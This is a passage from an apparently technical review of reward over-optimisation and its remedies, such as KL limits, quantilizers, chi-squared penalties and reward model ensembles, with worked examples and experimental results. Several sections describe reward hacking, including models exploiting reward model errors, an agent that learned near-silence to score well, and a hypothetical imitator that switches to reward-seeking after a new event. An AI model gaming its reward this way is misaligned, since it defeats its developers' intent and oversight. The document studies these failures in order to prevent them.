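A lower λ favours high scores more strongly. This reweighting improves the answers if the learned reward matches their quality, but *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows that it can amplify errors in the reward. For the hundred plans in case B, a λ of 10 gives about −5, while the best λ, about 60, gives 43.

A quantilizer makes every action it keeps 1/q times as likely, so its KL divergence from the base distribution is log(1/q), or 2.3 nats when q is 0.1. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for best-of-10. Limiting how much more likely any action can become also limits the KL divergence, but a low KL divergence doesn't stop a particular answer from becoming much more likely. Suppose the base model gives a certain answer once in a million times and the trained model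 gives it once in a hundred. The KL divergence can be only about 0.08 nats, although the answer has become 10,000 times as likely. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence would make no answer more than 1.09 times as likely.

Early stopping ends training after a set number of steps, or when a check on the model's quality stops improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Adding a KL penalty affected true reward in much the same way as stopping earlier, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Like a KL penalty, a limit on steps restrains the overall change but doesn't guarantee a limit for each answer.

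### How true reward rises and then falls

Human judgements were too expensive for Gao and colleagues to measure over-optimisation directly. They let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges and counted its score as the true reward. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised GPT-3 models against those. The true reward rose, peaked and fell, both with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gain in true reward:

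best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β how strongly over-optimisation counteracts it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the curve would peak at a KL divergence of 4 nats (about best-of-150) and the gain would be gone at 16 nats (about best-of-24-million).

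Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a lower β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to the safe limit for the other.

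They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, since regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise would not reverse the gains. They did not expect models of that time to be capable of adversarial Goodhart, and warned that the curves might stop holding once models became capable of it.

The pattern doesn't depend on a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. It uses GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true reward.

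### Why the fall begins, and when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the turning point geometrically. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. Each policy is then a point in a space with many dimensions, and the achievable points form a solid with flat faces. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function has a direction in which expected reward rises fastest.

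Moving straight along the proxy's direction also raises true reward if that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true one. But the policy eventually reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it, which still raises the proxy but may lower true reward.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the proxy is 2x + y and true utility is 2x − y, with x at most 3 and y at most 5. Their gradients are about 53 degrees apart. Starting from (0, 0), the agent follows the proxy's gradient to (3, 1.5), where true utility is 4.5. It can't increase x further, so it increases y alone until it reaches (3, 5). This raises the proxy from 7.5 to 11 but lowers true utility to 1.

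Their stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the two directions. The agent stops when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the fastest possible rate

Below that rate, the path has turned so far from the proxy's direction that some reward function within θ of the proxy would be falling. In the example, the proxy rises by about 2.24 per unit of distance at first and by 1 after the turn. With θ at 53 degrees, the threshold is 1.79, so the agent stops at (3, 1.5) and keeps the 4.5. Neth's version of early stopping needs someone to monitor whether true utility is falling, but this one needs only the limit on the angle.

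The rule makes the agent stop even if the true reward is still rising. If true utility were 2x + 3y, which is closer to the proxy, the agent would stop at 10.5 when 21 was available. Karwowski and colleagues tested small simulated worlds with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the runs. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. If the assumed angle is too small, the rule may offer no protection.

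### Heavy-tailed scores

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail when the errors in the proxy have a heavy tail. Suppose the chance that the base model's answer scores above t is 1/t², so one answer in a million scores above 1,000. If training raises the chance of such answers to 1 in 100, they contribute at least 10 to the average score, and the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats, as calculated above. If training instead raises the chance of answers scoring above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, they also contribute at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats.

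The model can reach any average score while keeping its KL divergence from the base model as close to zero as it likes, by choosing ever rarer and higher-scoring answers. Nearly all its answers stay the same, so if true utility has a light tail, average true utility stays close to the base model's, however high the scores. With best-of-n, by contrast, an answer whose base probability is one in a trillion can become at most n times as likely, whatever its score.

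The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also extend their result that more optimisation keeps helping when errors are independent and light-tailed, showing that it holds for KL penalties. When they attacked a reward model, they did not find an exploit that raised the average score much for a small KL divergence. A policy that gave their highest-scoring text 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of over 13 nats.

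Rewards that level off, like the sigmoid rewards discussed earlier, remove the heavy tail, but they can introduce a new error if true utility is heavy-tailed. For example, capped rewards can penalise a trading system equally for a large loss and a ruinous one.

### Staying near an imitation

A KL penalty also relies on the base model being a good guide to what people would do. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that even if a trained model is close to an imitation of a trusted person, and the imitation is close to the person, the trained model may not be close to the person. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, but the imitation has too little evidence to rule it out and gives it a 1 per cent chance. The KL divergence of the person from the imitation is only 0.01 nats. A model that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence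 from it but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does something the person never does.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every pattern a computer program could produce and gives simpler ones more weight. One such pattern is "behave like the person until some new event happens, then pursue the highest reward". No data from before the event can count against it, as with the disaster model that made Cohen and Hutter's agent cautious. If the extra clause takes 20 bits to describe, this pattern keeps at least about a millionth of the weight of simply behaving like the person. After the event, an agent can switch to it for a one-time penalty of about 14 nats and then follow it indefinitely.

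Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of this in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher, rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies, and limited its divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. The agent learned to say almost nothing, because the student then often said nothing either, and the reward model scored an empty reply as neutral. The agent used most of its allowed divergence on its first few silences, after which the base model gave further silence a high probability.

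Producing an event that the base model gives a 1 in 22,000 chance uses 10 nats of KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would behave like the agent. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the base model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent of the time. Making conversations longer without raising the total KL limit didn't make silence less frequent, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to limit the KL divergence of a whole conversation rather than its average per word.

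The experiment supports the claim that a system can behave in simple, inhuman ways within a small KL allowance. It doesn't test whether a more capable agent would use the allowance for something dangerous. The same weakness affects best-of-n and quantilizers when their base distribution is learned. If a model trained to imitate people gives an action a 1 per cent chance, best-of-10 may take it almost 10 per cent of the time, even if no person would ever take it.

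Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the person assigns to it, and uses the leftover probability to ask for human help. If the true description of the person is among those hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so a system kept close to the imitator also stays close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

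### Limiting the ratio, not its logarithm

Other researchers have kept the penalty but changed the measure of distance. The chi-squared divergence (χ²) is the average, over the trained model's answers, of how many times likelier each has become, minus 1. Because it doesn't take the logarithm, it penalises large increases much more heavily:

| Change to the base model | KL (nats) | χ² | Largest increase in any answer's probability |
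|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 10 times |
| Quantilise, q = 0.1 | 2.3 | 9 | 10 times |
| Give a one-in-a-million answer 1% of the time | 0.08 | 100 | 10,000 times |

By KL divergence the last change is the smallest, and by χ² it is the largest. A limit on χ² also limits the harm that errors in the proxy can do:

expected error ≤ √( (1 + χ²) × mean squared error under the base model )

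Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee of this kind for a proxy whose correlation with true reward is r under the base policy. Measuring both gains in standard deviations under that policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) )

If r is 0.9 and the agent gains 1 on the proxy at a χ² of 1, it gains at least 0.63 in true reward. At a χ² of 10, the same proxy gain does not guarantee any gain in true reward.

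They compare how often each policy visits each situation, as well as which actions it takes there. This matters for agents that act over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changed the actions but led to very different blood sugar levels. The table gives the true reward in four of their tests, where higher is better. The two limits in the chatbot test differ only in the divergence, because a single answer involves no later situations.

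| Task | Base policy | No limit | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 |

Any of these limits is far better than none. The χ² version has a large advantage only for blood sugar, and most of that advantage comes from comparing situations, since KL on situations and actions reached −48.9. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at its best penalty strength. A developer who couldn't measure true reward would have to guess that strength, though they found that χ² worked well over a wider range.

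Huang and colleagues apply χ² to sampling, starting from a weakness of best-of-n. If n is too small, the sample may miss the good answers, but increasing n exposes the choice to more of the reward model's errors. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so the expected error is at most √(n × mean squared error). They prove that in some problems the harm grows at about this rate.

Their alternative gives each answer a weight of

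max(0, (score − t) / λ)

where t is a threshold that makes the average weight 1. The algorithm estimates t from a batch of answers, then draws new ones and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. This resembles a quantilizer with a soft edge, since it drops everything below the threshold and favours answers more the further they are above it. Once there are enough draws to apply the rule accurately, further draws don't increase the optimisation pressure, which depends on λ.

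For the hundred plans, setting t to zero makes each plan's chance of being chosen proportional to its score. The hospital then gets about 47 in case B, the same as with best-of-2, but drawing more plans doesn't move the result towards −900. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method's accuracy didn't fall. The developer still has to choose λ.

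### Choosing the limit

A developer who can judge the true quality of some answers can use them to choose n in best-of-n sampling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, an algorithm that uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to estimate where true reward peaks. It also works for two variants of best-of-n, one that picks among the n answers at random, favouring higher scores, and another that draws a random number of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. When scores are evenly spread, the second variant comes within 0.007 nats of the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence, without retraining.

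Khalaf and colleagues justify the search with a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. They state it for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. If 100 plans are numbered from lowest to highest score, and only plans 51 to 60 and plan 100 are good, the chance of getting a good plan is 11 per cent with one draw and 13 per cent with best-of-2. It then falls to about 9 per cent with best-of-7 and rises to 63 per cent with best-of-100. The claim holds for best-of-n if true utility changes direction at most once as the score rises, as it does in case B. Even then, the sample must include some of the harmful answers, which may be very rare.

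Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, instead derive a limit from the number of comparisons M behind the reward model. If K is the permitted KL divergence, σ the standard deviation of true reward and p the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, then

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √( 2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)) )

The comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of which are relevant, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The best of N normally distributed values is roughly σ × √(2 log N) above average, which gives the second part of the limit. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every answer is relevant, 600 comparisons support a K of about 7 nats, and 300,000 support about 13, so 500 times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only a little over a third.

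They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. With noise-free comparisons, the predicted curve explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak true reward. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to log M fitted almost equally well.

Aouad and colleagues assume that the true rewards are independent and normally distributed, so an answer that nobody has compared is worth the average. In their model, a developer who exceeds the recommended K gains nothing further from the reward model. In case B, a plan that nobody has tried may have a loss of 1,000, and a K based only on the number of comparisons would not account for that.

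## Experiments that compare modelled uncertainty with limited search

A limit on KL divergence applies to every answer, whether or not the reward model scores it accurately. Developers can instead model the uncertainty by training several reward models and being cautious where their scores differ. Researchers have tested this method both with and without a limit on the search. Tests of quantilizers and Bayesian agents are rarer and mostly small, and hardly any run both on the same problem.

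### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of models that score the same thing. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a much larger reward model supplied the true reward. They combined the five scores in three ways:

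| Rule | Reward for an answer |
|---|---|
| Mean | Average of the five scores |
| Worst case | Lowest of the five scores |
| Uncertainty-weighted | Average minus a multiple of the variance |

Only the mean corresponds to Armstrong's mixture utility. The other two add caution to it, as the worst-case rules do.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives all three from one formula, based on the imaginary opponent from robust control:

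reward = −β × log( average of e^(−score / β) )

If β is very large, the opponent can do almost nothing and the result is the mean score. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the uncertainty-weighted rule, which subtracts the variance times 1/(2β) from the mean. With other distributions, that rule can be far too cautious. Suppose eight of ten models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. With β at 0.2, the full formula gives about −0.7, but the uncertainty-weighted rule gives −2.2, which is lower than any of the ten scores. A variance estimated from five models also has a typical error of about 71 per cent.

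Coste and colleagues first tested best-of-n sampling, with n up to 12,500 and reward models of 44 million parameters. All three rules ended with a higher true reward than the average for a single reward model. The improvement was about 30 per cent with clean training data and about 75 per cent when a quarter of the comparisons were mislabelled. With the mislabelled data, the true reward still fell eventually with the mean rule, but not with the two cautious rules.

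In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't stop it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. This small penalty didn't noticeably reduce performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong, and performance fell significantly. Measuring the uncertainty therefore allowed a much looser limit on the search, though it didn't remove the need for one.

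Disagreement within the ensemble explains part of the difference. With wrong labels, it grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but only by about 20 per cent under the uncertainty-weighted rule. An agent that is not penalised for disagreement among the models tends to move towards answers that some of them overrate.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and made five reward models from each, so that they could compare ensembles built from different language models with ensembles built from a single one. The reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models built from different language models scored the same 16 answers, they gave their highest scores to different answers more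 than half the time.

For the largest models, best-of-n summaries beat the original system's summaries in 85.3 per cent of comparisons when chosen using a single reward model, 87.3 per cent using an ensemble whose members shared an origin, and 90 per cent using a more varied ensemble. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked at least as well as the more cautious ways of combining them, and taking the lowest score was generally worse. Coste and colleagues had found more benefit in caution, so the evidence doesn't settle whether a cautious rule is better than averaging.

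Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model, trained on the same preference data, as their main judge. During reinforcement learning, the judge's scores sometimes fell while the training reward rose, most often with single reward models and least often with the varied ensembles. Scores from a second judge, a language model that had not seen the preference data, fell in more cases, so the first judge had probably learned some of the same errors as the reward models being tested.

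### Errors that every model shares

Some of these failures occurred with every member of the ensemble. In the preference data, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers were lists, but after reinforcement learning on the varied ensemble, about half of the system's answers were. Summaries from systems trained for quality doubled in length and copied more of the source text. Summaries from systems trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

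All the reward models gave these changes higher scores, so comparing their scores did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but underestimate it far from that boundary, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error. Suppose each of J models has an error made up of a shared part with variance S and an independent part with variance I. Then

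variance of the average score's error = S + I / J

expected disagreement = I × (J − 1) / J

If S and I are both 0.5, the error variance is 1 for one model, 0.6 for the average of five and 0.505 for the average of a hundred. Averaging a hundred is slightly less accurate than averaging two models with fully independent errors, which would give 0.5. Disagreement between the models doesn't depend on S, so it can be low even when the shared error is large.

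Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share. If every model overrates an answer by 3, the scores are the same as if the answer were 3 better. Finding the error requires outside evidence about quality. If that evidence comes from another imperfect judge, the judge's own noise looks like a shared error, so they recommend two outside judges whose errors are independent.

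The remaining error matters more as search increases. With normally distributed errors of variance v, the best of K answers is overrated on average by at most √(2 × v × log K). For K = 1,000, this bound is about 3.7 with one of the models above, 2.9 with five and 2.6 with a hundred. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result, that if the members of an ensemble share a bias, the trained system converges on the behaviour that their biased average rates highest. So an ensemble can still suffer the second-level Goodhart failure that the AI Safety Camp team described.

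In the hundred-plan example, suppose five reviewers score every plan and each has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the hidden loss of 1,000. If they notice it independently, at least one reviewer will notice it 31 times in 32. One is enough, because a single reviewer who subtracts 1,000 lowers the plan's mean score by 200. Choosing by the mean score therefore leads to the same plan as choosing by the lowest score.

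| Rule | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, take the top plan | 95 | −400.5 |
| Five independent reviewers, take the top plan | 99.7 | 67.8 |
| Five reviewers who all notice or all miss the loss, take the top plan | 95 | −400.5 |
| No reviewers, draw from the top 45 plans | 68 | 55.8 |
| Five reviewers who all notice or all miss the loss, draw from the top 45 plans | 73 | 66 |

Five reviewers with the same blind spot are no better than one. In case B, combining the reviewers with a random draw works better than using either alone, because the draw limits the damage when all the reviewers miss the loss. In case A, the draw leaves the hospital 22 points worse off.

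### Penalties for unfamiliar answers

Some recent methods measure how unusual an answer is instead of scoring it with several models. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and their method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score.

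They generated up to 512 answers per problem with a 3-billion-parameter language model and counted an answer as good only if it was correct. The table gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
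| Harder mathematics | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| Varied hard reasoning | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On school mathematics, the penalty prevented most of the fall. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. But on both harder sets, the best method was to ignore the reward model and choose the most familiar answer. This is closer to copying ordinary behaviour than to maximising a corrected utility function, so the experiment also supports the case for staying near a base distribution.

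Yu and colleagues consider the chi-squared limit of Huang and colleagues too conservative, because it penalises unusual answers even when the reward model is unlikely to be wrong about them. They report that the earlier method struggled to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n, while theirs beat that baseline by about 3 percentage points on school mathematics. The two methods, both of which Block worked on, were tested in separate experiments, and the new method's penalty also needs a suitable weight.

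Other work puts the uncertainty inside the reward model. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build each reward from a small number of non-negative hidden factors, so that the reward depends less on features such as length. They report substantially less over-optimisation than with strong alternatives. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers a reward when the model is uncertain or when the people who supplied the preferences disagreed. It may fail to lower a mistaken reward if those people all make the same mistake and the model is confident in it.

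### Both responses in one robot planner

The closest experiment to a direct comparison comes from robotics. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studied simulated robots that start from a policy copied from recorded behaviour. At each step, the planner tries 256 random variations on the policy's next 20 actions, scores them with a reward learned from preferences, and carries out the first action of their weighted average. Harder search puts more of the weight on the highest-scoring plans. In the main tests the planner used the simulation's exact physics, so the planner's failures could not have come from mispredicting how the robot would move.

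| Task and training labels | True reward, softer search | True reward, harder search |
|---|---|---|
| Running, crowd-sourced | 480 | 262 |
| Hopping, crowd-sourced | 468 | 356 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer, 2,000 synthetic | 899 | 948 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic | 950 | 436 |
| Sliding a plate, 2,000 synthetic | 977 | 319 |

More labels made harder search safe for the drawer but not for the plate. With 300 comparisons labelled by one of the researchers, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs at every harder setting, although the copied policy opened it every time. The learned rewards predicted between 75 and 97 per cent of held-out labels correctly, so good accuracy on ordinary examples did not guarantee safe planning.

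Bakshi and Bose then derive a limit from the size of the reward's errors. Let σ be the standard deviation of these errors across the planner's own options. The gain in true reward that the planner can be sure of is

gain in score − σ × √χ²

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from giving every option equal weight. Suppose that the 256 scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and that σ is 0.3. Taking the top plan raises the score by about 2.8, but √χ² is 16, so the guaranteed gain is about −2. Drawing from the top tenth, as a quantilizer would, raises the score by about 1.75 with a √χ² of 3, for a guaranteed gain of about 0.85.

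The best guarantee comes from a soft-edged version of this draw, like Huang and colleagues' method. The amount of search depends on σ, which Bakshi and Bose estimated from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own plans. This calibrated method was the safest remedy they tested. It kept 86 to 94 per cent of the copied policy's reward on the drawer and plate tasks, whereas harder search on a learned reward lost up to 76 per cent in some of their tests. Ensembles and uncalibrated chi-squared weights did well on some tasks and badly on others. Labelling more of the planner's own trajectories helped most.

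The safest planner still did slightly worse than the copied policy on those two tasks, where that policy was already close to the best possible. It was also too cautious on tasks where more search would have helped. The calibration used true rankings from the simulation. With a real robot, a person would have to rank the plans, and the method can't detect a bias that this person shares with the learned reward. The result is still some evidence for measuring the uncertainty first and using it to set the limit.

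### Quantilising with corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt and colleagues tested quantilising agents in a world of 25 squares. One, two or four goal squares had a true reward of 0.9. One corrupt square appeared to give a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and the other squares gave 0.1. They compared a quantilising agent at three reward thresholds with Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, and with a "softmax" version that chooses better-looking actions more often. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps.

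| Goal squares | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilising agent | An even draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

The first three columns of results show the average true reward per step. The last shows the expected reward for an agent that picks one of the goal and corrupt squares uniformly at random and stays there. All three thresholds exclude the ordinary squares, so in theory the quantilising agent should match the last column. It came close with two or four goals but fell well short with one, presumably because of how the program learned or estimated the rewards. Results also varied widely between runs, since an unlucky draw leaves the agent on the corrupt square.

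The paper also analyses a Bayesian agent that allows for corruption, though the experiment didn't include one. This agent knows how many squares may be corrupt and maximises expected true reward. If it can't find out which squares are corrupt, it settles on the square that looks best given its beliefs. In some possible worlds, that square is corrupt and has the lowest true reward. With 100 risky squares, of which two may be corrupt, the agent can lose 0.99 reward per step compared with an agent that knows the truth. A quantilising agent loses at most about 0.26 if high rewards are common enough.

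These are worst cases, so the result reproduces the dispute about when to trust the agent's beliefs.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the Bayesian agent's average loss falls to zero if it can learn about each square from a place known to be safe, or from more than twice as many places as could be corrupt. For example, a robot whose reward sensor fails in the shower could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. With reports from enough places, most would be right, and the agent would not need to choose at random.

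### Inferring the true reward from the stated one

Inverse reward design gives an agent uncertainty about its goal by treating the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose a reward that works well in the environment they have in mind. The agent works out how it would behave there under the stated reward, then asks how good that behaviour would be according to each possible true reward:

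probability of the stated reward, given a true one ∝ e^(β × expected true reward of the behaviour)

Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible true reward. In the paper's main example, a designer trains a robot on maps with grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. Since the training maps had no lava, true rewards that differ only in the value of lava explain the designer's choice equally well. The robot therefore stays uncertain about the value of lava, even if the stated reward gives lava a definite number.

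Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging over these possibilities would discard the uncertainty, because it amounts to planning with the average reward. Suppose a shortcut across lava saves 2 points and the robot thinks crossing is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises the average reward takes the shortcut. Their robot instead plans for the worst of the rewards it has sampled and goes round. Averaging would also lead the robot to go round if its beliefs included that unfamiliar terrain is more often harmful than helpful, as Armstrong would recommend.

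The experiment measured how often robots entered lava on test maps where it covered 5 per cent of the squares. Robots using inverse reward design with worst-case planning avoided lava far more reliably than robots that followed the stated reward literally. The method worked even when the robot had only 50 raw measurements per square and no label for lava. Results were worse when the designer first trained a classifier to sort squares into known types, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

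The experiment's main comparison includes neither a quantilizer nor a mixture maximiser, so the benefit could come from either the inference or the worst-case planning. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because changing which outcome counts as zero can change the robot's choice. The average conditions of the training map worked best as the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution would keep the robot away from an unexpected pot of gold, and that the method needs a reasonable approximation to the true reward among its candidates.

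### Equal weights and optimised portfolios

Investors face a similar choice, but they can eventually measure the result. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared dividing money equally among the available assets with 14 portfolio models on seven sets of returns. The models included standard optimisation, which balances estimated return against estimated risk, and Bayesian versions that shrink uncertain estimates or combine them with a prior.

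No model consistently beat equal weights on return per unit of risk, value to a cautious investor, or the amount of trading required. Errors in the estimates reduced performance by more than optimisation improved it. In calculations based on the US stock market, standard optimisation and its extensions needed about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights for a portfolio of 25 assets, and about 6,000 months for one of 50.

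*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) replied that the earlier tests had used poor inputs, because they estimated future returns from short, recent periods. With longer histories, or even simple and plausible assumptions about returns, optimised portfolios usually beat equal weights. So a maximiser with sensible beliefs can do better than equal weighting, but adding Bayesian corrections to poor data may not be enough.

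Equal weighting is closer to copying ordinary practice than to quantilising, because it ignores the estimated returns. The errors in these tests were also mostly noise, so the evidence mainly concerns regressional Goodhart.

### What limited search costs

In its 2025 paper on technical AGI safety, Google DeepMind expects satisficers and quantilizers to lose too much performance to be worthwhile. The robot experiments show how much performance a strict limit could lose if the reward were accurate. With the true reward, hard search raised the running robot's result from the copied policy's 412 to 980. With the learned reward, even the softer search reached only 480.

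A uniform limit can also reduce performance when the reward is flawed, as Coste and colleagues found when they relied on a strong KL penalty alone. *ARMOR* (2026) studies language models that have begun to over-optimise. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training improved briefly and then became unstable. A weight of 1 restrained the model but penalised useful and harmful changes alike.

A lower proxy score is a loss only if true utility falls too. In the boat race, going round in circles scored only about 20 per cent more than winning. Everitt and colleagues therefore estimate that a quantilizer could choose from a large range of winning routes if it accepted a score about 20 per cent lower. Khalaf and colleagues found that a softened version of best-of-n, with a well-chosen setting, kept true reward at the method's peak and avoided the later fall. In that test the right limit did not reduce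 true reward, but choosing it required knowing the true reward.

The alternatives have a drawback too, which is the extra computing they need. An ensemble of five needs five reward models, and the more varied kind needs five language models trained from scratch. Heavy search takes a lot of computing even without an ensemble. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on specialised chips to generate and score 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts, whereas a limited search would have stopped much earlier.

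Google DeepMind's judgement is therefore most convincing when developers can easily check results or keep correcting the reward, because a strict limit on search then prevents gains they could have made safely. It is less convincing when nobody can check the highest-scoring options, since an unrestricted search may do worse than ordinary behaviour. Bakshi and Bose's calibrated planner lost 6 to 14 per cent of the copied policy's reward on two tasks. That loss is small compared with never getting a drawer open, but anyone who could have used the copied policy would have done better with it.

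## What each rule does over many decisions and when it builds a successor

Bakshi and Bose's planner chose a new plan at every step, and a hospital will need new rotas for as long as it is open. Over many choices, small departures from ordinary behaviour can add up to a large one. A capable agent may also face choices that affect what makes its later decisions, such as whether to rewrite itself, build a helper or let someone switch it off.

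### Drawing again and again

In a single choice, a quantilizer with fraction q has an expected hidden loss of at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. Taylor used two simple games to show that this limit doesn't hold for repeated choices. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The base distribution makes every number equally likely, and q is 12.5 per cent.

If the agent quantilises each game separately, it draws both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1. It could instead treat the two games as one choice, rank all pairs of numbers by their sum, and draw from the top 12.5 per cent, which are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Suppose a hidden loss occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. In ordinary play this happens 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64 of the time. Quantilising each game separately causes the loss every time, so the expected hidden loss is 64 times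 that of ordinary play. Quantilising the pair causes it one time in eight, which is 8 times the ordinary rate.

| Method | Average total score | Largest possible multiple of ordinary hidden loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 1 | 1 |
| Quantilise each game at 12.5% | 1.88 | 64 |
| Quantilise the pair at 12.5% | 1.67 | 8 |
| Quantilise each game at 35.4% | 1.65 | 8 |

Over n separate choices, the limit is (1/q)^n. If a hospital draws one plan each month from its top 45, the limit is about 2.2 for one month and about 14,500 for a year.

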